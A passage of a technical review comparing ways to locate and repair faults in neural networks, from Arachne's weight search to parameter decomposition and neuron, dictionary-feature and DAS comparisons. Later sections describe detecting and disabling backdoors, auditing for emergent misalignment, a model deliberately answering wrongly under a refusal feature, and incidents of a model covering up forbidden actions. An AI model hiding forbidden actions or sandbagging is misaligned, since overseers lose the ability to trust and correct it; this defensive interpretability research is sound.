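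An engineer can reduce the problem by using the neuron's general description only as a starting point. She can check the sign and strength of the suspect neuron's activation on the failing inputs, trace the earlier neurons that drive it, and compare the result with the neuron's usual modes. If the neuron is active for an unfamiliar reason, she should look for the fault in the earlier neurons before anyone edits the suspect neuron's weights.

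## The case for blaming weights instead of activations

An engineer who blames a neuron or a direction still has to change weights to make a lasting repair, so she could search for faulty weights from the start. Some researchers who do this look only for weights they can change to fix failures without breaking much else, whether or not a person can interpret those weights. Others try to divide a network's weights into parts that make sense on their own.

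A single weight can also be a more precise target than a neuron. In the husky classifier, for example, snow counts too heavily towards "wolf". If one neuron represents snow and feeds the final layer, it has a separate weight for each label, so the engineer can lower its weight to "wolf" without changing its weight to "ski slope".

### Arachne's two scores

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Arachne, which looks for weights like these. It considers only the weights into the final layer, because searching the whole network would cost too much and changes to earlier layers tend to have wider effects. Each weight gets two scores on the failing inputs:

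gradient loss = ∂L/∂w_ij

forward impact = o_i × w_ij

Here w_ij is the weight connecting neuron i to label j, o_i is the neuron's activation, and L is the network's error. Gradient loss measures how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. Forward impact measures how much the weight currently contributes to the label's score. Sohn and colleagues kept the two measures separate because the weight with the most impact isn't necessarily the cause of the mistake.

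For each failing input, Arachne shortlists the 20 weights with the highest gradient loss. From the shortlist it keeps the Pareto front, which consists of the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. Suppose the classifier gives a husky a 70% probability of being a wolf. With the usual loss function for classifiers, the gradient loss of a weight into a wrong label is the label's probability multiplied by the neuron's activation:

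| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "wolf" | Gradient loss | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Pine | 3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Fur | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The snow weight scores higher than the fur weight on both measures, so Arachne drops the fur weight. It keeps the pine weight, which has the highest gradient loss, even though pine contributes little to the wrong answer. The pine neuron is so active that a small change to its weight would shift the answer a lot. This sensitivity makes the weight useful for a repair, but it is weak evidence that pine caused the mistake.

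Arachne then searches for new values with particle swarm optimization, which keeps 100 candidate sets of values and moves each one towards the best sets found so far. It scores each candidate by

fitness = (N_patched + 1)/(L_neg + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(L_pos + 1)

N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of inputs that stay correct, out of 200 that the network originally got right. L_neg and L_pos are the network's errors on the two groups, which let the search detect progress before any answer changes.

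Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three deliberately under-trained image classifiers with accuracies of 85% to 87%. In each of 30 attempts per classifier, they tried to correct one misclassified image without misclassifying any of the 200 correct ones. With both scores, Arachne succeeded in 63% of attempts on road signs, 37% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% on clothing. With gradient loss alone, it succeeded in 27% of attempts on road signs and 20% on photographs, and changing randomly chosen weights never worked.

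The comparison probably overstates the full method's advantage, some of which may come from having more weights to adjust. Sohn and colleagues write that the two simpler methods chose as many weights as there were failing images, which in this test means one. The full method could keep every weight on the Pareto front, and it kept about five on average in a later experiment with five failing images.

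A revised version of the paper, *Arachne* (2019), replaced the particle swarm with another search algorithm, differential evolution, and added a test on tweets about airlines.

### Backdoors and unfairness

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* describes SHARPEN, which looks for faults first in whole layers and then in individual neurons, and changes the weights and biases of the neurons it identifies. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. Each participant's share is the average difference it makes when it joins each possible group of the others. Nobody can calculate these shares exactly for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them with Deep SHAP, which compares activations with reference values in a single backward pass.

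The paper's main example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. A small patch of pixels, for instance, might make the network label any image "goldfish". SHARPEN runs a triggered image through the attacked network and through a clean version of the same network, and calculates each neuron's contribution S in both. The neuron's suspiciousness is

|S_faulty − S_clean|

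SHARPEN averages these differences over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then selects the highest-scoring neurons within them. It adjusts those neurons' parameters with an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients.

To check the localization, the researchers ran the same repair on randomly chosen neurons and on the neurons that SHARPEN ranked as least suspicious. The table shows how much of each problem the repair removed.

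| Problem | Random neurons | Least suspicious | Most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, photographs | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial attack, photographs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 95.0% |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 36.4% | 16.7% | 90.8% |

This is much better evidence than DeepFault's because the researchers repaired the network instead of only activating suspicious neurons. The ranking mattered a great deal for the backdoor and the adversarial attack. It mattered less for unfairness, where repairing random neurons removed over a third of the problem. Apparently, changes to many different parts of that network could partly fix it.

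SHARPEN also did better than two other repair tools. Across five fairness tasks, it reduced unfairness by 78% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.8%. IDNN, which freezes the outputs of suspicious neurons, reduced unfairness by 68% and lowered accuracy by 4.0%. SHARPEN cut the success rate of adversarial attacks on two classifiers by 95.0% and 99.8%. CARE, which combines causal analysis with a particle swarm, cut it by 90.1% and 96.2%.

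But the backdoor example depends on having a clean copy of the network. An engineer with such a copy could use it instead, and an engineer looking for an ordinary fault usually has no correct version to compare against.

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) adapts Arachne to networks that make more mistakes about one group of people than another. It keeps the two scores and the focus on the final layer, but calculates the scores separately for each group and weights them by how unequal the mistakes are. In the paper's example, a classifier misclassifies three women and one man out of five women and five men. A fair classifier with four mistakes would be expected to misclassify two of each, and the imbalance gives a weighting of about 3. The search for new values then uses whichever measure of fairness the engineer chooses.

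Openja and colleagues report that, on four image and four tabular datasets, FairFLRep consistently improved fairness more than existing methods, including Arachne, while preserving accuracy. Removing the fairness weighting from either the localization or the repair made the results worse. The same network can therefore have different "faulty" weights depending on whether the engineer wants to reduce mistakes or distribute them more equally.

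### Damage outside the repair set

None of these searches involves working out what a neuron means. Arachne tries new weight values and counts the answers that change, so polysemanticity might seem irrelevant.

But a weight from a polysemantic neuron passes on the neuron's response to every feature that activates it. Suppose the snow neuron also responds to open sky, and the classifier recognizes some real wolves only because the sky behind them activates this neuron. Lowering its weight to "wolf" would correct the errors on huskies but make the classifier misclassify those wolves. The search can avoid this only if its 200 correctly classified images include some of those wolves. If they make up 0.1% of the images that the classifier gets right, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Even if they make up 0.5%, the chance is 37%.

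Choosing weights instead of neurons gives even less protection when there are only two labels, as in FairFLRep's tasks. A neuron affects the choice between two labels only through the difference between its two final weights, so changing either weight changes the neuron's influence on both answers.

Arachne's results show how much a small repair set can miss. In one experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave it five photographs of cats that the CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled as dogs. The repairs reduced this mistake by 21% on new images and, on average, broke fewer than one of the 200 correctly classified images in the repair set. Across all 10,000 test images, however, they fixed about 106 and broke about 98. Retraining on the same set produced a larger net gain but disrupted far more answers, fixing 549 and breaking 452.

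This damage could have causes other than mixed neurons. About 51 of the broken images were dogs, as you'd expect if the repairs simply made the classifier more likely to answer "cat". Sohn and colleagues describe Arachne as shifting a network's priorities rather than teaching it anything new. The repairs also broke about 14 images of frogs and 11 of birds. Neurons shared between cats and these animals could explain that, but so could ordinary resemblance, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

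The damage also accumulates. Sohn and colleagues next tried to repair 20 mistakes, one after another, in a fully trained classifier. Arachne fixed 15 of them, and none of those fixes caused a new error in its repair set. But accuracy on 5,000 other images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers.

### Weights as a sum of components

An engineer could better predict the side effects of changing a network's weights if she knew what those weights did. The function of an individual weight is seldom clear when the neurons it connects are polysemantic. Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for larger parts that might be easier to understand. The method rewrites the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which ideally performs one small part of the computation.

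*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) credits the approach to Braun and colleagues, who introduced it earlier that year. The components have to add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. In the first version, every component was as large as the entire network, so storing a thousand components would have taken a thousand times the memory. The stochastic version made the components much smaller by splitting each weight matrix W into pieces of the simplest kind:

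Wx ≈ Σ (V_c · x) U_c

Each piece measures how far the activation vector x points along V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. A piece is much like a neuron without its nonlinearity, except that it can read from and write to any combination of neurons, so a computation spread over fifty neurons could still be one piece. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets them handle features in superposition.

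A second network learns to predict how important each piece is at every token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly replaces the matrix with

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ

where each m_c can take any value from g_c to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while the method may weaken or remove a piece with an importance of 0. The outputs should stay nearly the same whatever values the method picks. A separate penalty keeps the importances low, which pushes the decomposition towards using few pieces at a time.

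The 2025 version picked the values of m_c at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added a search for the values that do the most damage. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

Testing combinations matters because the effects of different pieces can cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "wolf" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the apparently unimportant pieces together would classify both as unimportant. An engineer who then removed only one of them would change the score by 5. Because VPD tests combinations, it has to count both as important.

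The strict test also rules out a decomposition that memorizes the data. Without the test, a method could create a separate component for every training example, switch on only that component when the example appears, and reproduce every output perfectly without showing how the network works. Such a decomposition fails VPD's test because switching on the supposedly unused components ruins the output.

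### Taking a language model's weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the method used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. When they repeated the decomposition with limits from half to four times as large, the number of pieces used barely changed.

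Many of the pieces have recognizable roles. For example, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to the word "it". VPD also works on attention blocks, which contain no neurons to blame. Two pieces, in different matrices, together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention, whereas removing most other pieces from the same matrix had little effect. Someone searching for a faulty attention head would have to find this one mechanism several times. The physics model's flaw also involved attention heads, so faults do occur outside the MLP blocks.

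The researchers then edited a single piece by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and hardly anywhere else, even on the same character in other contexts. They replaced its output direction U with one that promotes the letter "o", so the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Because V determines when the piece is active and U determines its effect, an engineer can make a more selective edit this way than by changing a whole neuron.

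Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA changed the emoticons with fewer side effects both near them and in the rest of the text. With only ten examples, it did better near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a behaviour with unusually clear pieces, and they suggest that hand editing may be most useful when training examples are scarce. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small hackathon project on the same model, found that fine-tuning worked better when restricted to the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

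These experiments added or changed behaviour, and nobody has yet shown that VPD can locate an unexplained fault. Its account of the model is also incomplete, so it could easily miss a subtle fault. When the researchers kept only the important pieces, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. At 2.94, the model gave the correct next token about 80% of its original probability and performed no better than the original model had after about 12% of its training.

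A low importance score also doesn't guarantee that a piece is unimportant. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83, as measured by KL divergence. After 320 steps, the difference was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such searches isn't necessary, since an engineer is unlikely to make those exact edits, but they don't know how much resistance is enough.

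A short list of pieces that seem responsible for a behavior can mislead for the same reason. In one case study, researchers looked for the pieces that make the model close an angle bracket. They kept only those that seemed important, which left 14. Removing two of these from the full model reduced the probability of the bracket from 55% to 5%, but the set of 14 stopped working as soon as an adversary could partly restore the other pieces. The set was therefore a very incomplete explanation, even though the two pieces were real causes.

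Parts of the weights can be polysemantic too. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether V · x was strongly positive or strongly negative. They penalised frequently used pieces to help separate such jobs. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one reader worried that the approach relies on each mechanism being used rarely, while the mechanisms behind dangerous behaviour might be active much of the time. The respondent pointed to the pieces for recent tokens, which are active almost everywhere, but conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

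*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, raises a more basic doubt about treating weights as sums of components. Suppose a network must double two features that it stores in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4, which is wrong. You could treat the shared weight as one component, but Olah and colleagues expect other cases in which features share a weight only partly and each would work best with a different value. In those cases, it might not be possible to split the weights into a neat sum.

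### Connections that serve no purpose

The note is mainly about interference weights, which are connections between features that exist only because the features' directions overlap. These weights are a problem for anyone who tries to trace faults through a network's weights.

The pentagon from the toy models shows how useless connections arise. The network has to copy five features through two dimensions, so each feature should connect only to itself. But the effective connection between two features is the dot product of their directions, so each feature has a connection of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. If an engineer ranked these connections by absolute size, the useless −0.81 connections would come just behind the useful ones.

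Negative connections between features usually do no harm, because the final ReLU turns a negative reading into zero. But if one feature is present at strength 1 and another, on the far side of the pentagon, is present at strength 0.5, the weaker feature's reading is 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31. The ReLU turns that into zero, so the output omits a feature that was present. A connection that makes no difference for nearly every input can therefore still cause a rare failure.

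Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, it is the difference between the network's actual connections and those it would have had with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a connection is interference if removing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. When they trained a simple toy model twice from different random starting points, the useful connections were similar both times, but the interference was not. In a more realistic toy model, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

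*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found the same overlap in a trained transformer, where helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. One feature responds mainly to the endings of French and other European words, yet its largest connections to the output promote Arabic script. Another feature responds to line breaks. Its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text, but a second path through the attention block almost exactly cancels the effect of position. If that feature became active in the wrong place, an engineer who followed the largest weights would wrongly blame position.

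Ranking connections by their effect on the output makes such mistakes less likely. In the tiny transformer, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were about ten times as large as those of the strongest harmful ones. But these effects were averaged over ordinary text, and the pattern may not hold for a rare failure. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. If so, ignoring those weights would hide the fault.

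Even if the engineer correctly blames an interference weight, she can't just delete it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" results from multiplying stored weights that other connections also use, rather than being stored as its own number. Changing those weights to remove one connection would alter many others. Writing out all the tiny transformer's connections separately takes about 331 million numbers, or 114 for every parameter it has.

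## Which unit isolates a cause better in direct comparisons

Much of the evidence for each unit comes from researchers who had already chosen that unit. It is fairer to compare neurons, dictionary features and fitted directions using the same model, inputs and score. The SHIFT experiment made a similar comparison, and dictionary features easily beat neurons. But its "neurons" could be coordinates of the residual stream, which are harder to justify as natural units than the hidden units of an MLP block. In 2026, Arora and colleagues properly tested the hidden units on a grammar benchmark that the SHIFT researchers had built for dictionary features.

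### Choosing the right verb

The task is to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". After "The secretary near the cars", it should give "has" a higher probability than "have", even though the nearest noun is plural. The benchmark has four sentence patterns, and each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs only in number. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that control the verb form, and 40 other pairs to test their findings.

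They ranked the candidate parts by attribution and took the top k as the circuit. Their measure, m, is the model's preference for the right verb, meaning the right verb's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) minus the wrong verb's. They averaged m over the test sentences in four conditions:

- m(M), with the model intact
- m(∅), with every candidate part ablated
- m(C), with every candidate part ablated except the circuit
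- m(C̄), with only the circuit ablated

Ablation here means setting a part to its average activation. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, rather confusingly, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the intact model's logit for the right verb is 4 higher than for the wrong one, and 0.5 higher with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives a difference of 3.8, so its faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. The model without the circuit still gives 1.9, so completeness is 1.4/3.5, or 0.40. The circuit can therefore reproduce nearly all of the effect, but other parts can reproduce 40% of it when the circuit is gone. If this behavior were a fault, repairing only the circuit would probably leave some of it in place. Measuring completeness helps detect these backup copies,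 which can mislead someone who ablates one neuron at a time.

Neither ratio measures whether ablating a circuit harms the model's other abilities, because m depends only on the two verbs. A circuit could score perfectly even if ablating it ruined the model's ability to use French.

### Reading neurons before the down projection

An MLP block first calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix called the down projection, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 activations before this step and 4,096 numbers after it. Earlier circuit studies had used the outputs of the down projection as their "neurons", but these have no privileged basis, since each is a weighted sum of all the activations.

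Arora and colleagues first switched from measuring the block's outputs to measuring the activations before the down projection, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Much of the neurons' poor record therefore came from measuring the outputs instead. Dictionary features still had a small lead, which disappeared when the researchers also changed the attribution method.

The usual method, which Marks and colleagues also used, is integrated gradients. It gives only an estimate, found by averaging the gradient at several points, which took ten backward passes in this set-up. The replacement, RelP, needs one. It treats every nonlinear step as linear for the given input, but only when calculating gradients, so the model's output doesn't change.

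The Swish function inside a gated neuron shows why this helps. Swish multiplies its input x by s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is at its lowest point, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying the input by the gradient would score the input zero, even though the output is not zero. RelP holds s(x) fixed at its current value of 0.22, so the gradient is 0.22 and the input's score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals the output.

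RelP also freezes the attention pattern and the divisor in the rescaling step. Where a gated neuron multiplies two factors together, each factor would otherwise get credit for the whole product, so RelP halves the gradient. The score for a part v is then

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the sentence and x′ its partner. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to rank the parts, and ran the final tests on the original model.

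With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This figure counts the same neuron at two text positions twice, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. RelP helped the SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help the residual stream SAEs. Neurons and SAE features therefore performed about equally well, and the researchers report that tests on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

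The comparison didn't put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Their dictionaries had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, and the circuit could include an SAE's reconstruction error as an extra part. A tie is a good result for neurons because they have no reconstruction error and don't require training a dictionary.

An engineer may not have a partner for every failing sentence. Arora and colleagues tested this case by repeating the search with only the original sentences, using zero instead of the partner's activation as the comparison point. With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were still considerably smaller than those made of the other kinds of part, and RelP reduced the number of neurons further.

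The connections between the neurons are less compact. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. An engineer can therefore get a short list of neurons that may be causing a fault, but would still need a long account to explain how they work together.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The grammar test measured how many neurons a circuit needs, but not whether a person can tell what those neurons do. To study that, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B a set of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this one, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already traced this kind of reasoning in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

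For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers read automated descriptions of these neurons, chose 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in the transcoder study. To check them, the researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as their labels would predict, but changing the states group left it unchanged.

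One neuron in layer 23 had an especially large effect. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its usual value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. A model with a fault in this neuron might well answer "Texas" when asked for the capital.

The neuron contributes through its negative activations, as do 13 of the 23 neurons in the list, so DeepFault's threshold could miss more than half of the list.

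The experiment shows that an engineer can find neurons with clear and separable effects without training a dictionary, but it does not show that the whole circuit is readable. The 23 neurons are about 9% of those that RelP found, and the researchers picked them because their descriptions made sense. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group them.

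### Changing one fact about a city

The grammar comparison did not include fitted directions, but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does. *MIB* is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models. Half of it covers circuits, and RelP was the best attribution method on that half when Arora and colleagues tested it. The other half covers causal variables, which are intermediate quantities a model might calculate on the way to an answer, such as the digit to carry in an addition.

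To test whether some part of a model holds a variable, the researchers copy that part's activation from one run into another. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, which requires carrying a 1. They also run it on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and copy the suspected carry signal from that run into the first. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

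RAVEL, which uses facts about cities, is the task closest to fault repair. A method has to find the part of the activation vector that holds, say, a city's continent. If researchers copy that part from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that it's in France and that people there speak French. Half the questions concern the swapped fact and half concern other facts, so a method loses points if it fails to make the change or if it alters something else. A swap that changed nothing would score about 50%.

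The researchers compared five choices of what to swap:

- the whole activation vector
- a selection of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- a selection of SAE features
- a selection of the vector's own coordinates
- directions learned by distributed alignment search (DAS)

For the components, features and coordinates, a trained mask selects which ones to swap. DAS has more freedom because it can change the directions themselves. It starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until swaps along them give the predicted answers as often as possible. The table gives the scores as percentages, averaged over layers.

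| Unit | Gemma 2: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Coordinates | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| DAS directions | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |

DAS came first in all six columns, 4 to 9 points ahead of the coordinates, which beat the SAE features by 1 to 4 points. That second gap is small, and in the best single layer of Gemma 2 the SAE features were a point ahead on both continent and language. But the results don't suggest that the SAEs separated these facts better than the raw vector did.

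DAS also beat coordinates on the multiple-choice tasks, and coordinates beat SAE features, sometimes by wider margins. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a simple multiple-choice question, Gemma 2 scored 77% with DAS, 63% with coordinates and 51% with SAE features. Mueller and colleagues cite a similar result from 2024, when Chaudhary and Geiger tested open-source SAEs on factual knowledge in GPT-2 small. Those SAEs struggled to match plain coordinates on RAVEL, and none came close to DAS. The newer comparison used much larger models and more recent SAEs, so the weakness wasn't limited to GPT-2.

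### What counted as a neuron

Mueller and colleagues say that SAE features are no better than neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that neurons are as good as SAE features, but the two groups define "neuron" differently. In MIB, a neuron is any single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it, and the tests on cities used the residual stream. For Arora and colleagues, as for Tigges and colleagues, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block, which they read after the nonlinearity.

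The residual stream has essentially no privileged basis, so it's surprising that its coordinates did so well. This may be partly because the score doesn't depend on how many coordinates the mask selects, so a large enough selection can work even if no coordinate means anything alone. Suppose the continent direction is spread evenly over all 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2's stream. Each coordinate then holds less than 0.05% of the direction's squared length, but a mask that selects half of them captures half of it.

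The MIB result is stronger evidence against SAE features than it is for neurons. It gives an engineer no reason to blame an individual coordinate of the residual stream, and it provides no evidence either way about MLP neurons. Neither of these two studies compared MLP neurons and DAS directions on the same test.

The success of DAS also needs careful interpretation, because DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for the unsupervised methods rather than as a fair competitor. Even if a direction produces the predicted answers, the model may not normally use it as a single unit. After his experiment with a four-task steering vector, Hewitt concluded that researchers should rely on demanding evaluations rather than assume that a direction corresponds to a concept.

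DAS also depends on the researcher guessing correctly which variable to look for. On the carry digit, it scored 54% in Llama 3.1 but only 31% in Gemma 2, where swapping the whole vector scored 29%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a form that no set of linear directions can capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition built around MIB, in which one team made significant gains on causal variables using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections of the activations. If some variables are nonlinear, an engineer who traces a fault to the best available direction could still miss part of the cause.

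### Neurons as detectors and controls

A unit can also be useful for catching a failure as it happens or suppressing it. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared MLP neurons with trained tools for both purposes in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors promote. Using the neurons required no training or labelled examples.

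The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The gap in detection is expected because a trained classifier can combine thousands of weak signals, including ones unrelated to why the model misbehaves, while a neuron has to be a good detector as it is. The steering result matters more for fault localization because it involves an intervention. An engineer with too few failing examples to train a classifier or fit a reliable direction could try existing neurons first.

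However, steering with a neuron's output vector is different from repairing the neuron. Adding the vector everywhere, and not just where the neuron is active, uses the neuron only as a source of a good direction. The result is therefore evidence about output vectors as directions, and it leaves open whether the neuron they came from caused the behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap's work is closer to a real search for faults. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and used the differences to find neurons behind a hidden behaviour. The test models had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits picked up through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find them from the weights.

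An engineer can run this kind of audit without naming the fault in advance, but needs an earlier model without the fault, much as SHARPEN's backdoor repair needed a clean copy. Engineers working on a fine-tuned open model can often meet this requirement, since the base model is usually public. The audit doesn't help if the fault was already in the base model.

### Starting from failures

The grammar and city tests start from something the model does correctly. Mueller and colleagues removed every example on which the model got the original question or its counterfactual wrong, and they mention explaining failures as a possible extension. This filter makes sense for studying how a model stores a city's continent, but it removes the examples that someone debugging a model would start with.

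A circuit for a correct answer can also omit the parts that cause the wrong one. Partly for this reason, Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores, each summarized over a range of circuit sizes. The first goes up when the circuit contains parts that help the model answer correctly. The second measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so a circuit that does well on it has to include influential parts that hurt the model's performance as well as parts that help.

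Arad and colleagues report that one attribution method's circuits had an average faithfulness of 3.2 in Gemma 2 on a task about who gave what to whom, meaning the circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. The parts left out must, on balance, have weakened the full model's preference for the right answer. Those are the first parts for an engineer to examine when investigating a failure.

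Averaging over examples can hide a fault too. In the same competition, one team noticed that some connections had positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. The team filtered out those connections, and the circuits improved. But a connection that helps on 99 inputs and causes an error on the hundredth is a plausible fault, and this filter could remove it.

The need to know the variable in advance is harder to get around. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by steering. A direction from a general-purpose probe for models with hidden triggers, built from six questions, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. Supervised directions may therefore lose their benchmark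 advantage when nobody can supply the labels.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The city and grammar tests score only a few tokens at a time, so they could miss it too.

One study, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), did begin with wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the researchers added a sentence saying that the user planned to do harm with the answer. They found that harm-detecting features interacted with a refusal feature to stop certain attention heads from attending to the correct answer. Steering against the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

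Tracing the failure to one dictionary feature is impressive, but the reported results include no comparison with neurons or fitted directions. The researchers also knew what triggered the failure, because they had added the harmful sentence themselves, and each failing question had a nearly identical passing one. The feature may not even have been faulty, since a model that won't help someone who announces a harmful plan is arguably doing what its developers want, even if picking the wrong letter is a poor way to refuse. Weakening the feature to correct these answers could make the model more willing to help with real harm.

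Investigators of real misbehaviour seldom have data like the 300 matched pairs that Arora and colleagues had for every sentence pattern. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic to find the root causes of incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision. An investigator may have only one long transcript, and must decide which of the model's many choices in it was the failure before ranking any units.

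## Whether dictionary features are stable enough to take the blame

To find a dictionary feature, an engineer first has to train an SAE, and that training starts from random weights. If she trained it again from new random weights, she would often trace the fault to a different feature, even though the language model and its fault hadn't changed.

### Training the dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP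 block in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while dictionaries of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

The 0.7 threshold is lenient if the aim is repair. Removing one dictionary's snow feature might remove only 49% of its "shared" counterpart in the other, because the fraction removed is the square of the cosine similarity.

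Some of the unmatched features look valid on their own. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. An engineer who had trained only the first SAE would have no reason to doubt this feature.

How much instability matters depends on which features are unstable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times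 as many unstable features.

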